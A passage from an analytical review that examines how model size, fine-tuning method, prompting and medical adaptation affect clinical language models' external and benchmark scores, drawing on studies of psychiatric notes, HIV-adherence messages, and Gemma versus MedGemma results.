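The sign test probably understates the evidence in one respect, because it ignores the size of the differences, and the loss at least halved in every family. But it also overstates the evidence by counting the Mistral models as a family. They are only loosely related, since Mixtral has a different design from the other three and Mistral AI developed Nemo with NVIDIA. Leaving out the Mistral family raises the one-sided P value to 1/8. The pattern is worth taking seriously, but the evidence for it is much weaker than P < .001 suggests.

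The Colombian team describes its result as in line with previous findings and cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). That paper reports that models do worse on text from a different source than on the kind they were trained on, but that the gap stays roughly constant as performance on both improves. This supports the claim that larger models score higher on external data, but not the claim that they lose less, because the gap is about the same at every size. The paper also measures the gap in cross-entropy, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token, and a constant gap in cross-entropy need not be constant in F1.

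### One set of notes, several recipes

Frydman-Gani and colleagues controlled more than most studies of released models do, but several parts of the training still varied.

| Part of the study | Across the eleven models |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning documents and their labels | Same |
| Test documents and annotators | Same |
| Fine-tuning method | Same: low-rank adaptation (LoRA), with 4-bit weights |
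| Passes through the documents | One to four, chosen separately for each model |
| Fine-tuning software | Unsloth for seven models, Axolotl for four |
| Pretraining and the developer's own later tuning | Different between families, and possibly within them |

LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The comparison here is therefore between large and small models with light fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning might give different losses.

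The models fine-tuned with Axolotl had a mean loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.10 for those fine-tuned with Unsloth. The team used Axolotl for Llama 70B, Mixtral and both Aya models. Three of these had the smallest losses in the study, and the fourth, Aya 8B, lost less than any other model of 7B or 8B. The software may not be the cause, because three of the four are also the largest models in the study. Aya 8B may also have benefited because Cohere built the Aya models for 23 languages, including Spanish.

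However, the software can't explain the whole pattern. The team used Unsloth for all three Qwen models and Axolotl for both Aya models, and in both families the largest model lost less than the smallest. The three Mistral models fine-tuned with Unsloth lost 0.14, 0.08 and 0.05, from smallest to largest. The Llama results are the hardest to interpret because the software changed along with model size.

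The number of passes is harder to rule out. A model trained on the Manizales notes for four passes may come to depend more on their wording than a model trained for one. If the small models tended to get more passes, some of their extra loss would come from the additional passes.

A separate problem is that the models store each parameter in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory but rounds the values. The team warns that this rounding may do more damage in Spanish than in English, because Spanish is rarer in pretraining data. If it also damages small models more than large ones, the study overstates how much size would contribute at full precision.

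In the same study, the external score also changed when model size stayed constant. To make a model they could share without exposing patients, the team asked Llama 70B to write sentences around short phrases from the Manizales annotations. They assembled these sentences into 1,223 artificial documents and fine-tuned Mistral Small on them to produce Mistral-small-psych. It scored 0.81 in Manizales and 0.73 in Antioquia, while the same base model fine-tuned on real notes scored 0.86 and 0.81. Changing the fine-tuning data, and the schedule to suit it, therefore lowered the external score by 0.08, which is close to the 0.09 difference between Aya 8B and Aya 35B.

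All of these comparisons use a single external hospital. The two sets of documents also came from partly different sections of the notes. Both included the chief complaint, thought content and analysis, but only the Manizales set included current illness and objective findings, and only the Antioquia set included affect and sensory perception. The losses therefore reflect both a change of hospital and a change in the type of text. The models could rank differently at another hospital, especially those separated by a few hundredths.

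### Messages from people with HIV

Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, also compare model sizes on external data, but the data do not come from a second hospital. They wanted to detect when people with HIV might stop taking their medication. Each model had to assign a sentence to one of seven barriers to treatment, such as side effects or money problems, or to "None". In a second task, it had to choose one of four levels of risk.

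The main dataset has 13,780 sentences from an HIV chatbot's training material, conversations with its users, and 27 interview transcripts. The team randomly split them into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and added 700 artificial sentences to the training set. The external set has 1,000 sentences from online forums and from messages to a Quebec information service, most of which the team translated from French.

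The random split was by sentence, so sentences from one interview can appear in both the training and test sets. As with the tissue patches in PathMNIST, this overlap probably inflates the in-domain scores somewhat, and therefore the transfer losses too. It does not inflate the external scores.

These are the macro-F1 scores for identifying barriers:

| Model | Parameters | Parameters tuned | In-domain | External | Transfer loss |
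|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 small | 77M | All | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Flan-T5 base | 248M | All | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Flan-T5 large | 760M | 4.7M | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Flan-T5 xl | 3B | 9.4M | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Clinical-T5 base | 248M | All | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Clinical-T5 large | 760M | 4.7M | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| BERT-base | 110M | All | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| BioBERT | 110M | All | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
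| BioClinicalBERT | 110M | All | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

Flan-T5 is a general model family from Google. Like the Colombian models that tied in Manizales, its three larger sizes have the same in-domain score, but the largest, xl, scores highest on external data. It has twelve times as many parameters as base but scores only 0.03 higher on that data, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.68 to 0.74 for xl and 0.64 to 0.70 for base). On the risk task, Flan-T5 large had the best external score, 0.57, so the extra parameters of xl did not help.

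The fine-tuning method again changed with size. Ma and colleagues tuned every parameter of the small and base models but used LoRA for large and xl to save computation. Between models tuned the same way, the external score rose by 0.12 from small to base and by 0.03 from large to xl. It did not change from base to large, where the tuning method differed. The extra parameters may have had no effect at that step, or LoRA may have cancelled their benefit.

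The team suggests that smaller models transferred worse because they are more prone to overfitting, or learning patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. BERT-base fits this explanation, since it had the best in-domain score in the table and the largest drop in performance on transfer. But fine-tuning adjusted all 110 million of BERT-base's parameters and only 9.4 million of Flan-T5 xl's. In that sense BERT-base was the more flexible model during fine-tuning, and its larger drop may come from the fine-tuning method rather than its size.

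Size also predicted performance poorly across different methods. On the external barrier task, Flan-T5 xl beat every model that the team prompted without fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 scored 0.62, and five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters scored between 0.45 and 0.60. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

### General and clinical models on the same messages

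The Clinical-T5 models have the same sizes as Flan-T5 base and large, but their developers trained them on hospital notes. Ma and colleagues found that the general models did better, and that the gap widened with size. In-domain, it grew from 0.06 at the base size to 0.11 at the large size. Externally it grew from 0.10 to 0.13, going by the mean scores. (The paper lists the first external gap as 0.08, which does not match its own means.)

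The gap widened because Clinical-T5 scored lower at the larger size, by 0.05 in-domain and 0.03 externally, while Flan-T5 scored the same at both sizes. Clinical-T5's transfer loss shrank from 0.19 to 0.17 because its in-domain score fell more than its external score.

The team's explanation is that people with HIV write informally about their daily lives, while clinical models learned from a very different kind of text. This is plausible, and results on hospital text support it. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), which introduced Clinical-T5, reports an F1 of 0.745 for the large clinical model on questions about radiology reports, compared with 0.700 for a general T5 model of the same size. But a mismatch in style should hurt both sizes of Clinical-T5, so it does not explain why the larger one did worse.

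A shortage of pretraining text may explain why Clinical-T5 gained little from extra parameters. Its developers trained the base and large models from scratch, rather than from a general T5 model, on about 2 billion tokens of notes, going through the same text more than 15 times. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) found that models trained from scratch on a fixed amount of data eventually stop improving as they get larger, while models first trained on a large body of general text keep improving, though more slowly. The shortage does not explain a decline, and on hospital text the large Clinical-T5 still did better than the base one.

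LoRA may be a better explanation. In the 2023 experiments on hospital text, the developers fine-tuned all the parameters at both sizes, and the larger Clinical-T5 performed better. In the HIV study, full fine-tuning updated all the base model's parameters, while LoRA updated only 4.7 million in the large model. A model trained only on hospital notes needs substantial adjustment before it can classify chatbot messages, and light fine-tuning may not be enough. Flan-T5 needed less because it had already been trained on a broad range of ordinary language.

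If so, the gap widens because of how pretraining interacts with the fine-tuning method, and this has little to do with size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of medical adaptation, because Clinical-T5 is not a further-trained version of Flan-T5. The two models differ in the kind and amount of pretraining text, and only Flan-T5 was also trained to follow instructions.

The three BERT models differ much less. On external data, BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical papers, scored 0.01 above BERT-base, and BioClinicalBERT, which was also trained on hospital notes, scored 0.01 below it. The team reports P < .001 for BioBERT's lead, although the 95% intervals overlap (0.62 to 0.68 and 0.61 to 0.67). A p-value that small suggests that the test treated 300 random resamples of the same sentences as 300 independent results. More resampling would lower the p-value further without adding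 any new messages. All three BERT models have 110 million parameters, so the evidence that the gap widens with size comes entirely from the two pairs of T5 models.

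## Gemma and MedGemma at two sizes

Google's MedGemma models isolate the effect of medical adaptation better than Clinical-T5 does. Google trained Gemma 3 further on medical data and released the resulting models at 4B and 27B, so each medical model has a general counterpart of the same size. Testing all four on the same questions gives a two-by-two design, with size and medical adaptation as the factors.

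### Three differences from four scores

Write G4 and G27 for the scores of the two Gemma 3 models, and M4 and M27 for those of the two MedGemma models. Then:

- Size difference: G27 − G4 for the general models and M27 − M4 for the medical ones.
- Adaptation difference: M4 − G4 at 4B and M27 − G27 at 27B.
- Interaction: (M27 − G27) − (M4 − G4), or how much more the large model gained from adaptation than the small one.

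Rearranging the last formula gives (M27 − M4) − (G27 − G4), so the interaction also measures how much adaptation widened the gap between the two sizes. An interaction of zero means the effects of size and adaptation are additive.

Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a newer 4B model, also gives the four older models' scores on EHRNoteQA. This dataset has 962 five-choice questions about patients' discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital. Google lists EHRNoteQA as unseen at every stage of development, although MedGemma trained on chest X-ray reports from the same hospital.

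| | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Adaptation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | +1.4 |
| 27B | 90.3 | 90.7 | +0.4 |
| Size difference | +12.3 | +11.3 | Interaction: −1.0 |

The larger models score 11 to 12 points higher, while adaptation adds about 1 point. Adaptation gave the 4B model about 14 more correct answers and the 27B model about 4 more. Google ran each model once and gives no intervals. If the four models made independent errors, the interaction of −1.0 points would have a standard error of about 2.3 points. The standard error is probably lower because all four models answered the same questions, but the interaction could still easily be due to chance. The 27B model also had fewer errors to correct. Adaptation removed about 6% of the errors at 4B and 4% at 27B, a very small difference.

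Qwen3-VL 4B, a general model released about half a year after Gemma 3, scored 90.6 on the same questions, so the 12-point gap is not an inevitable result of having only 4 billion parameters.

### Exam questions and the choice of prompt

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, tested the same two-by-two on other questions and varied how they asked them. Their main test, MIRAGE, has 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing medical sets. The models had to answer from memory, without any reference text. The study, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in September, used four kinds of prompt:

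- Direct answer: the model picks an option without reasoning.
- Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step before it answers.
- Majority vote: the model produces five separate chains of thought, and the most common answer counts.
- Reasoning minimum: if the model's reasoning is too short, the researchers return the question and the reasoning so far with an instruction to keep reflecting. They repeat this until the total reaches a set number of tokens.

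These are the scores on MIRAGE:

| Prompt | Gemma 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | Adaptation at 4B | Adaptation at 27B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44.1 | 47.2 | 55.3 | 59.9 | +3.1 | +4.6 | +1.5 |
| Chain of thought | 40.2 | 46.6 | 58.4 | 61.7 | +6.4 | +3.3 | −3.1 |
| Majority vote | 41.7 | 49.2 | 61.2 | 76.9 | +7.5 | +15.7 | +8.2 |
| 128-token minimum | 45.5 | 48.0 | 62.1 | 58.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −6.5 |
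| 512-token minimum | 51.7 | 50.1 | 64.2 | 75.1 | −1.6 | +10.9 | +12.5 |
| 1,024-token minimum | 49.1 | 50.6 | 66.8 | 80.1 | +1.5 | +13.3 | +11.8 |

With direct answers, the result resembles the one on EHRNoteQA. Larger size adds 11.2 points for the general models and 12.7 for the medical ones, while adaptation adds much less. With majority voting, the size differences grow to 19.5 and 27.7 points, and the large model gains twice as much from adaptation as the small one.

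Each score has a 95% interval of ±1.2 points. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula calculated it from the number of questions, then widened it slightly because another language model had judged the answers. A human rater disagreed with that judge on 2 of 200 answers. If the errors are independent, the interval grows to about ±1.7 for a difference between two scores and ±2.4 for an interaction, which involves four. The interaction of 1.5 under direct answers is therefore compatible with zero, but the interactions of 8.2 under majority voting and −6.5 under the 128-token minimum are not. Under the 128-token minimum, the medical 27B model scored below the general one. For these four models, the size that appears to benefit more from adaptation therefore depends on the prompt.

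Part of the reason may be that some prompts brought out much less of what MedGemma 27B could do. In the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, MedGemma 27B answered each question once and scored 85.3% on MedQA, 70.2% on MedMCQA and 86.2% on the medical part of MMLU, the three largest sources in MIRAGE. A model with those scores would get about 65% on MIRAGE even if it got every question from the other two sources wrong. With a single chain of thought, MedGemma 27B scored 61.7%. Google may have tested a slightly different version of the model, but a better single prompt would probably have produced some of the apparent gain from voting.

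MIRAGE is also a less independent test of MedGemma than EHRNoteQA is. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) reports that the medical training included the training portions of MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, which supply 78% of MIRAGE's questions. MIRAGE is therefore mostly an in-domain test for MedGemma, which may be why adaptation improves scores more there.

The study's separate test on PubMedQA supports this explanation. Each PubMedQA question is about a research abstract. When the models were given the abstract and answered directly, Gemma scored 60.3 and MedGemma 73.1 at 4B, and 60.0 and 74.7 at 27B. Size made almost no difference, while adaptation added 13 to 15 points. When the models had to reason for at least 128 tokens, Gemma scored 76.0 and MedGemma 75.2 at 4B, and 72.1 and 76.1 at 27B. The reasoning removed MedGemma's lead at 4B and most of it at 27B. The lead under direct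 answers therefore probably came from practice with this kind of question rather than from medical knowledge that Gemma lacked.

### The Israeli board questions

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula also used 655 questions from Israel's 2022 board examinations for resident physicians. They chose these exams because they were recent and not originally in English, so the models were less likely to have seen the questions in pretraining. No model reached the pass mark of 65%. The intervals are wider for this set, at ±4.1 points for a score, about ±5.8 for a difference and about ±8.2 for an interaction.

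| Prompt | Gemma 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 27B | MedGemma 27B | Size gap, general models | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 35.7 | 37.3 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 12.4 | −1.6 |
| Majority vote | 37.6 | 37.0 | 52.1 | 57.3 | 14.5 | +5.8 |
| 256-token minimum | 43.5 | 40.8 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 10.1 | +0.2 |
| 512-token minimum | 52.5 | 42.1 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 1.4 | +13.4 |
| 1,024-token minimum | 50.2 | 43.2 | 51.0 | 60.3 | 0.8 | +16.3 |

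The general models' size gap falls from 12.4 points with direct answers to 1.4 with a 512-token minimum. The two rows differ only in how long the models had to reason. Gemma 4B gained 16.8 points and Gemma 27B gained 5.8. A hospital that tested both with direct answers would conclude that it needed the larger model, but it might choose the smaller if it allowed more reasoning. On MIRAGE, however, the general models were still 12.5 points apart with the same minimum.

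Medical adaptation made the 4B model worse on this exam when it had to reason at length. MedGemma 4B scored 10.4 points below Gemma 4B with the 512-token minimum and 7 or 8 points below it with the two longer minimums. At 27B, MedGemma scored higher than Gemma at all three minimums.

The researchers suggest that this reversal arose because medical training narrowed the 4B model's answers towards confident, formulaic ones. On unfamiliar questions, the model would settle on a wrong answer and more reasoning would reinforce it, while the general model's answers stayed varied enough for it to benefit from reconsidering. Their evidence comes from PubMedQA with the abstract supplied. Long reasoning turned 13.2% of MedGemma 4B's initially correct answers into wrong ones, and majority voting restored its score from 56.2, with a single chain of thought, to 74.3. If the model's errors vary between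 attempts, voting should cancel many of them.

They present this as a hypothesis, but their results on the board questions don't fit it very well. Majority voting barely changed MedGemma 4B's score, which was 36.9 with one chain of thought and 37.0 with voting. Longer reasoning didn't reinforce its mistakes on balance either, because its score rose from 37.3 with direct answers to 43.2 with the 1,024-token minimum, although Gemma 4B gained much more. The procedure may partly explain MedGemma's smaller gain. MedGemma models wrote longer reasoning at each turn, so they reached the minimum in fewer turns and received fewer instructions to reconsider. Asking both models to reconsider the same number of times would test this.

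### What the four scores identify

The adaptation difference is fairly easy to interpret at both 4B and 27B. At each size, Gemma 3 and MedGemma share an architecture and a pretrained checkpoint, so neither the number of parameters nor the original pretraining can explain why one scores higher. However, Google made MedGemma by returning to the pretrained checkpoint and repeating the later training with medical data added, rather than by training the finished Gemma 3 model further. The difference therefore also includes any variation between two runs of the general training.

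The size difference is harder to interpret, because the two sizes of Gemma 3 were trained on different numbers of tokens and the MedGemma models were built from them. Adding the medical models therefore gives a second estimate of the size difference, but it has the same confound as the first.

The interaction has its own problem, because Google did not adapt the two sizes in the same way. The *MedGemma Technical Report* describes these stages:

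| Stage | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B, text-only |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning the image encoder on 33 million medical images with text | Yes | No |
| More pretraining of the language model, with medical images | Yes | No |
| Distillation from a large teacher on medical questions | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including medical images | Yes |

The 4B model spent part of its extra training learning to work with a new image encoder, which was no use to it on text-only exams. To see the consequence, write e(A, N) for the points that adaptation A adds to a model of size N. Let T be the text-only adaptation that the 27B model received and V the adaptation with images that the 4B model received. The measured interaction is then

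e(T, 27B) − e(V, 4B) = [e(T, 27B) − e(T, 4B)] + [e(T, 4B) − e(V, 4B)]

The first bracket is the real interaction, which is how much more a larger model gains from the same adaptation. The second is the difference between the two adaptations at 4B. We can't separate them without e(T, 4B), the gain from giving a 4B model the text-only adaptation, and none of the four models is a 4B model adapted that way. The 8.2 points under majority voting could therefore arise because larger models benefit more from medical training, or because a 4B model given the text-only adaptation would also have gained more.

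Google also released a 27B MedGemma that accepts images. The EHRNoteQA comparison probably used this version, since the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* also gives image scores for its 27B model. This version is a closer match to the 4B model, but its training data included EHRQA, a set of questions about artificial patient records, and the 4B model's did not. That should have helped the 27B model on EHRNoteQA, yet its adaptation difference there was only 0.4.

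### Whether adaptation harms small models more

In 2024, the evidence seemed strong that medical adaptation damages small models much more than large ones. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models* (Dorfner, Dada et al., 2024) compared OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3, with Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 models at 8B and 70B. It tested them on MedNLI (deciding whether one statement about a patient follows from another), case questions from two medical journals, and a task that requires noticing when a record does not contain the answer.

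| Test | Llama 3 8B | OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 70B | OpenBioLLM 70B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 64.3 | 30.0 | 74.6 | 74.1 | +33.8 |
| JAMA cases | 57.1 | 17.9 | 65.0 | 66.4 | +40.6 |
| MedNLI | 74.1 | 44.9 | 79.4 | 80.9 | +30.6 |
| Noticing missing information | 56.3 | 1.6 | 91.7 | 62.9 | +25.9 |

These interactions are very large. Dorfner and colleagues suggested that the same amount of medical data changes a large model's parameters less than a small model's, so the large model forgets less of its earlier training. They said their results could not settle whether this is so, and noted that OpenBioLLM's developers did not disclose its training data.

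The comparison at 8B has a more basic flaw. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenBioLLM 8B as a descendant of plain Llama 3 8B and OpenBioLLM 70B as a descendant of the instruction-tuned 70B model. The 70B model therefore inherited Meta's instruction tuning, which the 8B model never had. Much of the 34-point drop on NEJM cases may reflect that difference. Such an effect can be large. In the 2024 tests, another medical model, Meditron 7B, scored 2.4% on MedNLI, where guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%. A score that low means the model usually failed to give a usable answer, regardless of its medical knowledge.

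Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models with the models they were built from. They chose the best prompt format for each model separately, using questions outside the test set, which matters because the prompt changed the MedGemma results so much. They counted a dataset as a win or loss for the medical model only if the difference was statistically significant. Three of the medical model families come in two sizes. The table shows the percentage of datasets they won and lost when the prompt contained no worked examples.

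| Family | Exam questions, small model | Exam questions, large model | Clinical notes, small model | Clinical notes, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM (8B, 70B) | 0 won, 54 lost | 8 won, 23 lost | 25 won, 38 lost | 0 won, 25 lost |
| Meditron (7B, 70B) | 0 won, 31 lost | 0 won, 38 lost | 33 won, 33 lost | 0 won, 75 lost |
| Med42-v2 (8B, 70B) | Not compared | Not compared | 38 won, 13 lost | 13 won, 25 lost |

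Small models do not consistently do worse. On exam questions, OpenBioLLM 8B lost to its base model more often than the 70B model did, but Meditron differed little between sizes. On clinical notes, the small model has the better balance of wins and losses in all three families. The evidence on notes is thin because it comes from at most eight datasets, and only three for Meditron 7B. The pattern on notes also reverses for Meditron when the prompt includes three worked examples.

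Google's figures for MedGemma are also mixed. On MedXpertQA, a difficult exam that Google kept out of MedGemma's training, adaptation raised the text score from 11.6 to 14.2 at 4B and from 15.7 to 25.7 at 27B. The interaction, meaning the extra gain at 27B, is 7.4 points. But guessing would score about 10% on these ten-option questions, so both 4B models scored only slightly above chance. The later MedGemma report gives the medical 27B model only 21.8, which would reduce the interaction to 3.5 points.

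On MMLU-Pro, which is not a medical exam, scores fell after adaptation from 43.6 to 39.1 at 4B and from 67.5 to 60.2 at 27B. The larger model lost more points, but both models lost slightly over 10% of their original score. The Gemma scores in this comparison come from an earlier report, so differences in testing may account for some of the loss.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) compares three smaller general models from outside the Gemma family with their medical versions. The models answered yes-or-no questions about treatments, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. They answered each question without a document, with a document that supported the correct answer, and with one that supported the wrong answer.

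| General model and its medical version | No document | Correct document | Incorrect document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, BioMed-Llama | 38.3 → 33.8 | 28.6 → 48.3 | 26.0 → 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Meditron3-Qwen2.5 | 83.3 → 83.8 | 76.7 → 87.6 | 54.7 → 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meditron3 8B | 77.9 → 82.4 | 70.0 → 91.1 | 37.8 → 60.8 |

Without a document, adaptation lowered the 1B model's accuracy by 4.5 points and raised the 8B model's by the same amount. This condition has only 81 distinct questions, so a handful of them could account for either change, and the two figures are weak evidence that adaptation harms small models more. With a correct document, adaptation added 19.7 points at 1B and 21.1 at 8B, so the gain was almost independent of model size.

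The medical model's gain at 1B may come from answering "no" more often rather than from reading the documents better. The correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of cases, and the general 1B model mostly answered "yes" when it had a correct document, so answering "no" more often would have raised its score. Even after adaptation, the 1B model scored 48.3%, far below the 73.5% it would have got by always answering "no".

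## A newer small MedGemma against an older large one

Google followed MedGemma 4B with MedGemma 1.5 4B, which has the same architecture and number of parameters, and kept the original 27B model available. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives scores for all three. Because the two 4B models are the same size, any difference in their scores reflects training and the way Google ran the tests. The difference in scores between the original 4B and 27B models reflects size, 10T more tokens of pretraining for the 27B model, and some differences in medical data. Comparing these differences shows how much new training can do relative to moving to the larger model. Below, "MedGemma 1" means the original release.

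### What Google changed

For version 1.5, Google froze MedGemma 1's image encoder and trained only the language model further. It also changed the prompts.

| Part | Addition in version 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Radiology data | 605,732 chest X-ray examples from India, 282,963 CT examples, 167,674 MRI examples, and 39,968 chest X-ray examples with boxes around anatomical structures |
| Pathology data | 335,825 whole slides, each with the text of its diagnosis |
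| Skin data | About 154,000 examples |
| Records | 9,809 questions about artificial patient records (EHRQA), about 8,250 laboratory reports, and 33,882 artificial health queries |
| Teachers for distillation | A better general teacher, plus specialised teachers for CT, MRI and pathology |
| Reinforcement learning | New rounds on X-ray, CT, MRI, slide and skin data |
| Testing | New prompts, and an instruction to "think silently if needed" on most medical text tests |

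The last row complicates the comparison because some of the difference between the two 4B models may come from the prompts. MedGemma 1 4B's scores on the older text exams match those in the 2025 *MedGemma Technical Report* to the decimal, so Google probably carried them over from tests that used the old prompts. Google says changing a prompt sometimes had a significant effect on a score.

### Gains, leads and losses

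| Test | Measure | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | MedGemma 1 27B | New version at 4B | 4B to 27B in version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide descriptions | ROUGE-L | 2.2 | 49.4 | 4.1 | +47.2 | +1.9 |
| Locating structures on X-rays | Mean IoU | 3.1 | 38.0 | 16.0 | +34.9 | +12.9 |
| Conditions on MRI volumes | Accuracy | 51.3 | 64.7 | 57.4 | +13.4 | +6.1 |
| MedQA | Accuracy | 64.4 | 69.1 | 85.3 | +4.7 | +20.9 |
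| MedMCQA | Accuracy | 55.7 | 59.8 | 70.2 | +4.1 | +14.5 |
| MedXpertQA, text questions | Accuracy | 14.2 | 16.4 | 21.8 | +2.2 | +7.6 |
| SlakeVQA | Word-overlap F1 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 70.3 | −12.5 | −2.0 |
| PubMedQA | Accuracy | 73.4 | 67.6 | 77.2 | −5.8 | +3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Accuracy | 39.1 | 33.8 | 60.2 | −5.3 | +21.1 |

On the three imaging tasks at the top, new training improved scores far more than the move to 27B did. The slide result is probably the least meaningful, although it looks the most impressive. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's text shares, in order, with the pathologist's. Google also used ROUGE-L as the reward in reinforcement learning, so it trained the model directly on the measure it later reported. MedGemma 1 could have scored 2.2 without misreading the slides, because a wordy paragraph shares few words with a terse diagnosis even when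 both name the same tumour. Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's large general models, scored only 12.2.

MedGemma 1 27B outperformed MedGemma 1 4B on X-ray localisation. But the new 4B model, which was trained on bounding boxes from the same dataset as the test, scored 22 points higher than the 27B model, which apparently had no such training.

The larger model keeps its lead on the exams. MedGemma 1.5 closed 22% of the gap between MedGemma 1 4B and the 27B model on MedQA, 28% on MedMCQA and 29% on the unseen text questions of MedXpertQA. The rest of the gap is not necessarily due to size. The general model Qwen3-VL 4B scored 76.8 on MedQA, which closes more than half of the gap there with no more parameters than MedGemma 1 4B.

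The losses at the bottom of the table are harder to explain. Google describes the 12.5-point fall on SlakeVQA, a set of questions about scans and X-rays, as minor, which seems an understatement. It also points out that the test is scored by word overlap with answers that have no standard wording. The new prompt encourages the model to give its reasoning before a short answer, and that alone could change the wording. The fall on PubMedQA amounts to 29 of 500 answers, and Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula produced larger changes on the same benchmark just by changing the prompt. Neither explanation works well for MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, too many for chance to produce a fall of 5.3 points. Google itself suggests that intensive training on images reduced the model's general ability.

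### How much of the EHRQA gap was size

On EHRQA, the small MedGemma 1 model scored 67.6, the newer small model 89.6 and the large MedGemma 1 model 90.5. The large MedGemma 1 model beat the small one by 22.9 points, but of those two, only the large one had trained on EHRQA, so the comparison confounds size with training.

The *MedGemma Technical Report* supplies a fourth score that helps to divide up the gap. Google first tested a text-only MedGemma 27B that had never trained on EHRQA, and it scored 86.3. (The 90.5 almost certainly belongs to the other 27B version, which accepts images.)

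| | Without EHRQA training | With EHRQA training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 67.6 | 89.6 | +22.0 |
| 27B | 86.3 | 90.5 | +4.2 |
| Difference between sizes | +18.7 | +0.9 | |

The original gap runs from the top left score to the bottom right one, and there are two ways to get there:

- Change the size first, then add the data: 18.7 + 4.2 = 22.9
- Add the data first, then change the size: 22.0 + 0.9 = 22.9

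The data account for either 4.2 or 22.0 of the 22.9 points, and both figures are correct. They differ because the training helped the 4B model much more, as it had more errors left to correct. Even with all four scores, there is no single answer to how much of the gap was due to size.

The four scores also don't cleanly separate the effects of model size and training on EHRQA. MedGemma 1.5 was also trained on laboratory reports and with a better teacher, so EHRQA may not account for all 22.0 points, and the two 27B versions differ in more than EHRQA training. Qwen3-VL 4B scored 87.3 with no indication that it was trained on EHRQA, so a 4B model can apparently get most of the way to the higher scores without extra parameters or training on that dataset.

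Practice on EHRQA is especially valuable because the training and test sets use the same 42 types of question. Google made the questions from complete, computer-generated medical histories of imaginary patients, with 42 patients used for training and 19 others for the test. With only 19 test patients, the remaining 0.9-point gap could easily be chance. The skill seems not to have carried over to real records, because version 1.5 gained just one point on EHRNoteQA, the unseen questions about discharge summaries.

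### Tests on unseen data

A gain on a task that the developer has just added to training is weak evidence of generalisation. The new model may read MRI scans better everywhere, or it may have learned the characteristics of one diagnostic network's scanners, the habits of its radiologists and the expected form of an answer. An external test can distinguish between these explanations, but Google's MRI test can't, because its cases come from the same network as the training cases.

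The extra training brought almost no benefit on Google's external X-ray tests, which used two public datasets that Google kept out of MedGemma's training. After training on more than 600,000 additional chest X-ray examples, the 4B model's score went from 48.1 to 48.2 on CheXpert and from 50.1 to 48.4 on ChestX-ray14. MedGemma 1 27B scored 49.9 on CheXpert and 45.3 on ChestX-ray14, so size did not help consistently either.

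MedXpertQA is more encouraging for the new model. On text and image questions combined, MedGemma 1 4B scored 18.8, MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 26.4 and MedGemma 1 27B scored 26.8. Google doesn't give the new image scores separately, but we can estimate them, because the MedGemma 1 4B figures imply that the combined score weights each of the 2,450 text questions and 2,000 image questions equally. On that basis, the 4B model's accuracy on image questions rose from 24.4% to about 39% with version 1.5, compared with about 33% for MedGemma 1 27B. If the estimate is right, this is the best evidence in Google's results that a small model with newer training can beat a larger one on unseen material.

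Google also ran the two 4B models on CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans that it marks as unseen. The task was to identify which of 18 conditions were present. Macro-F1 rose from 23.5 for the older model to 26.9 for the newer one, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 8.5. Google did not test the 27B model because the runs took too long, so these results can't be used to compare the 4B and 27B sizes.

Google credits MedGemma's lead over Gemini to medical training, but these F1 scores are low enough to need a baseline. Suppose a model answers "yes" to every question about a condition that a fraction p of patients have. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, so

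F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In a sample of 100 scans from the same set, the average condition was present in 17% of patients. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get an F1 of about 29%, or slightly less after averaging over common and rare conditions. Both MedGemma models score near that. A model that nearly always answered "no" would get an F1 close to zero, however often it was right. The scores could therefore reflect how often a model answers "yes" as much as how well it reads scans.

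### A radiology test from outside Google

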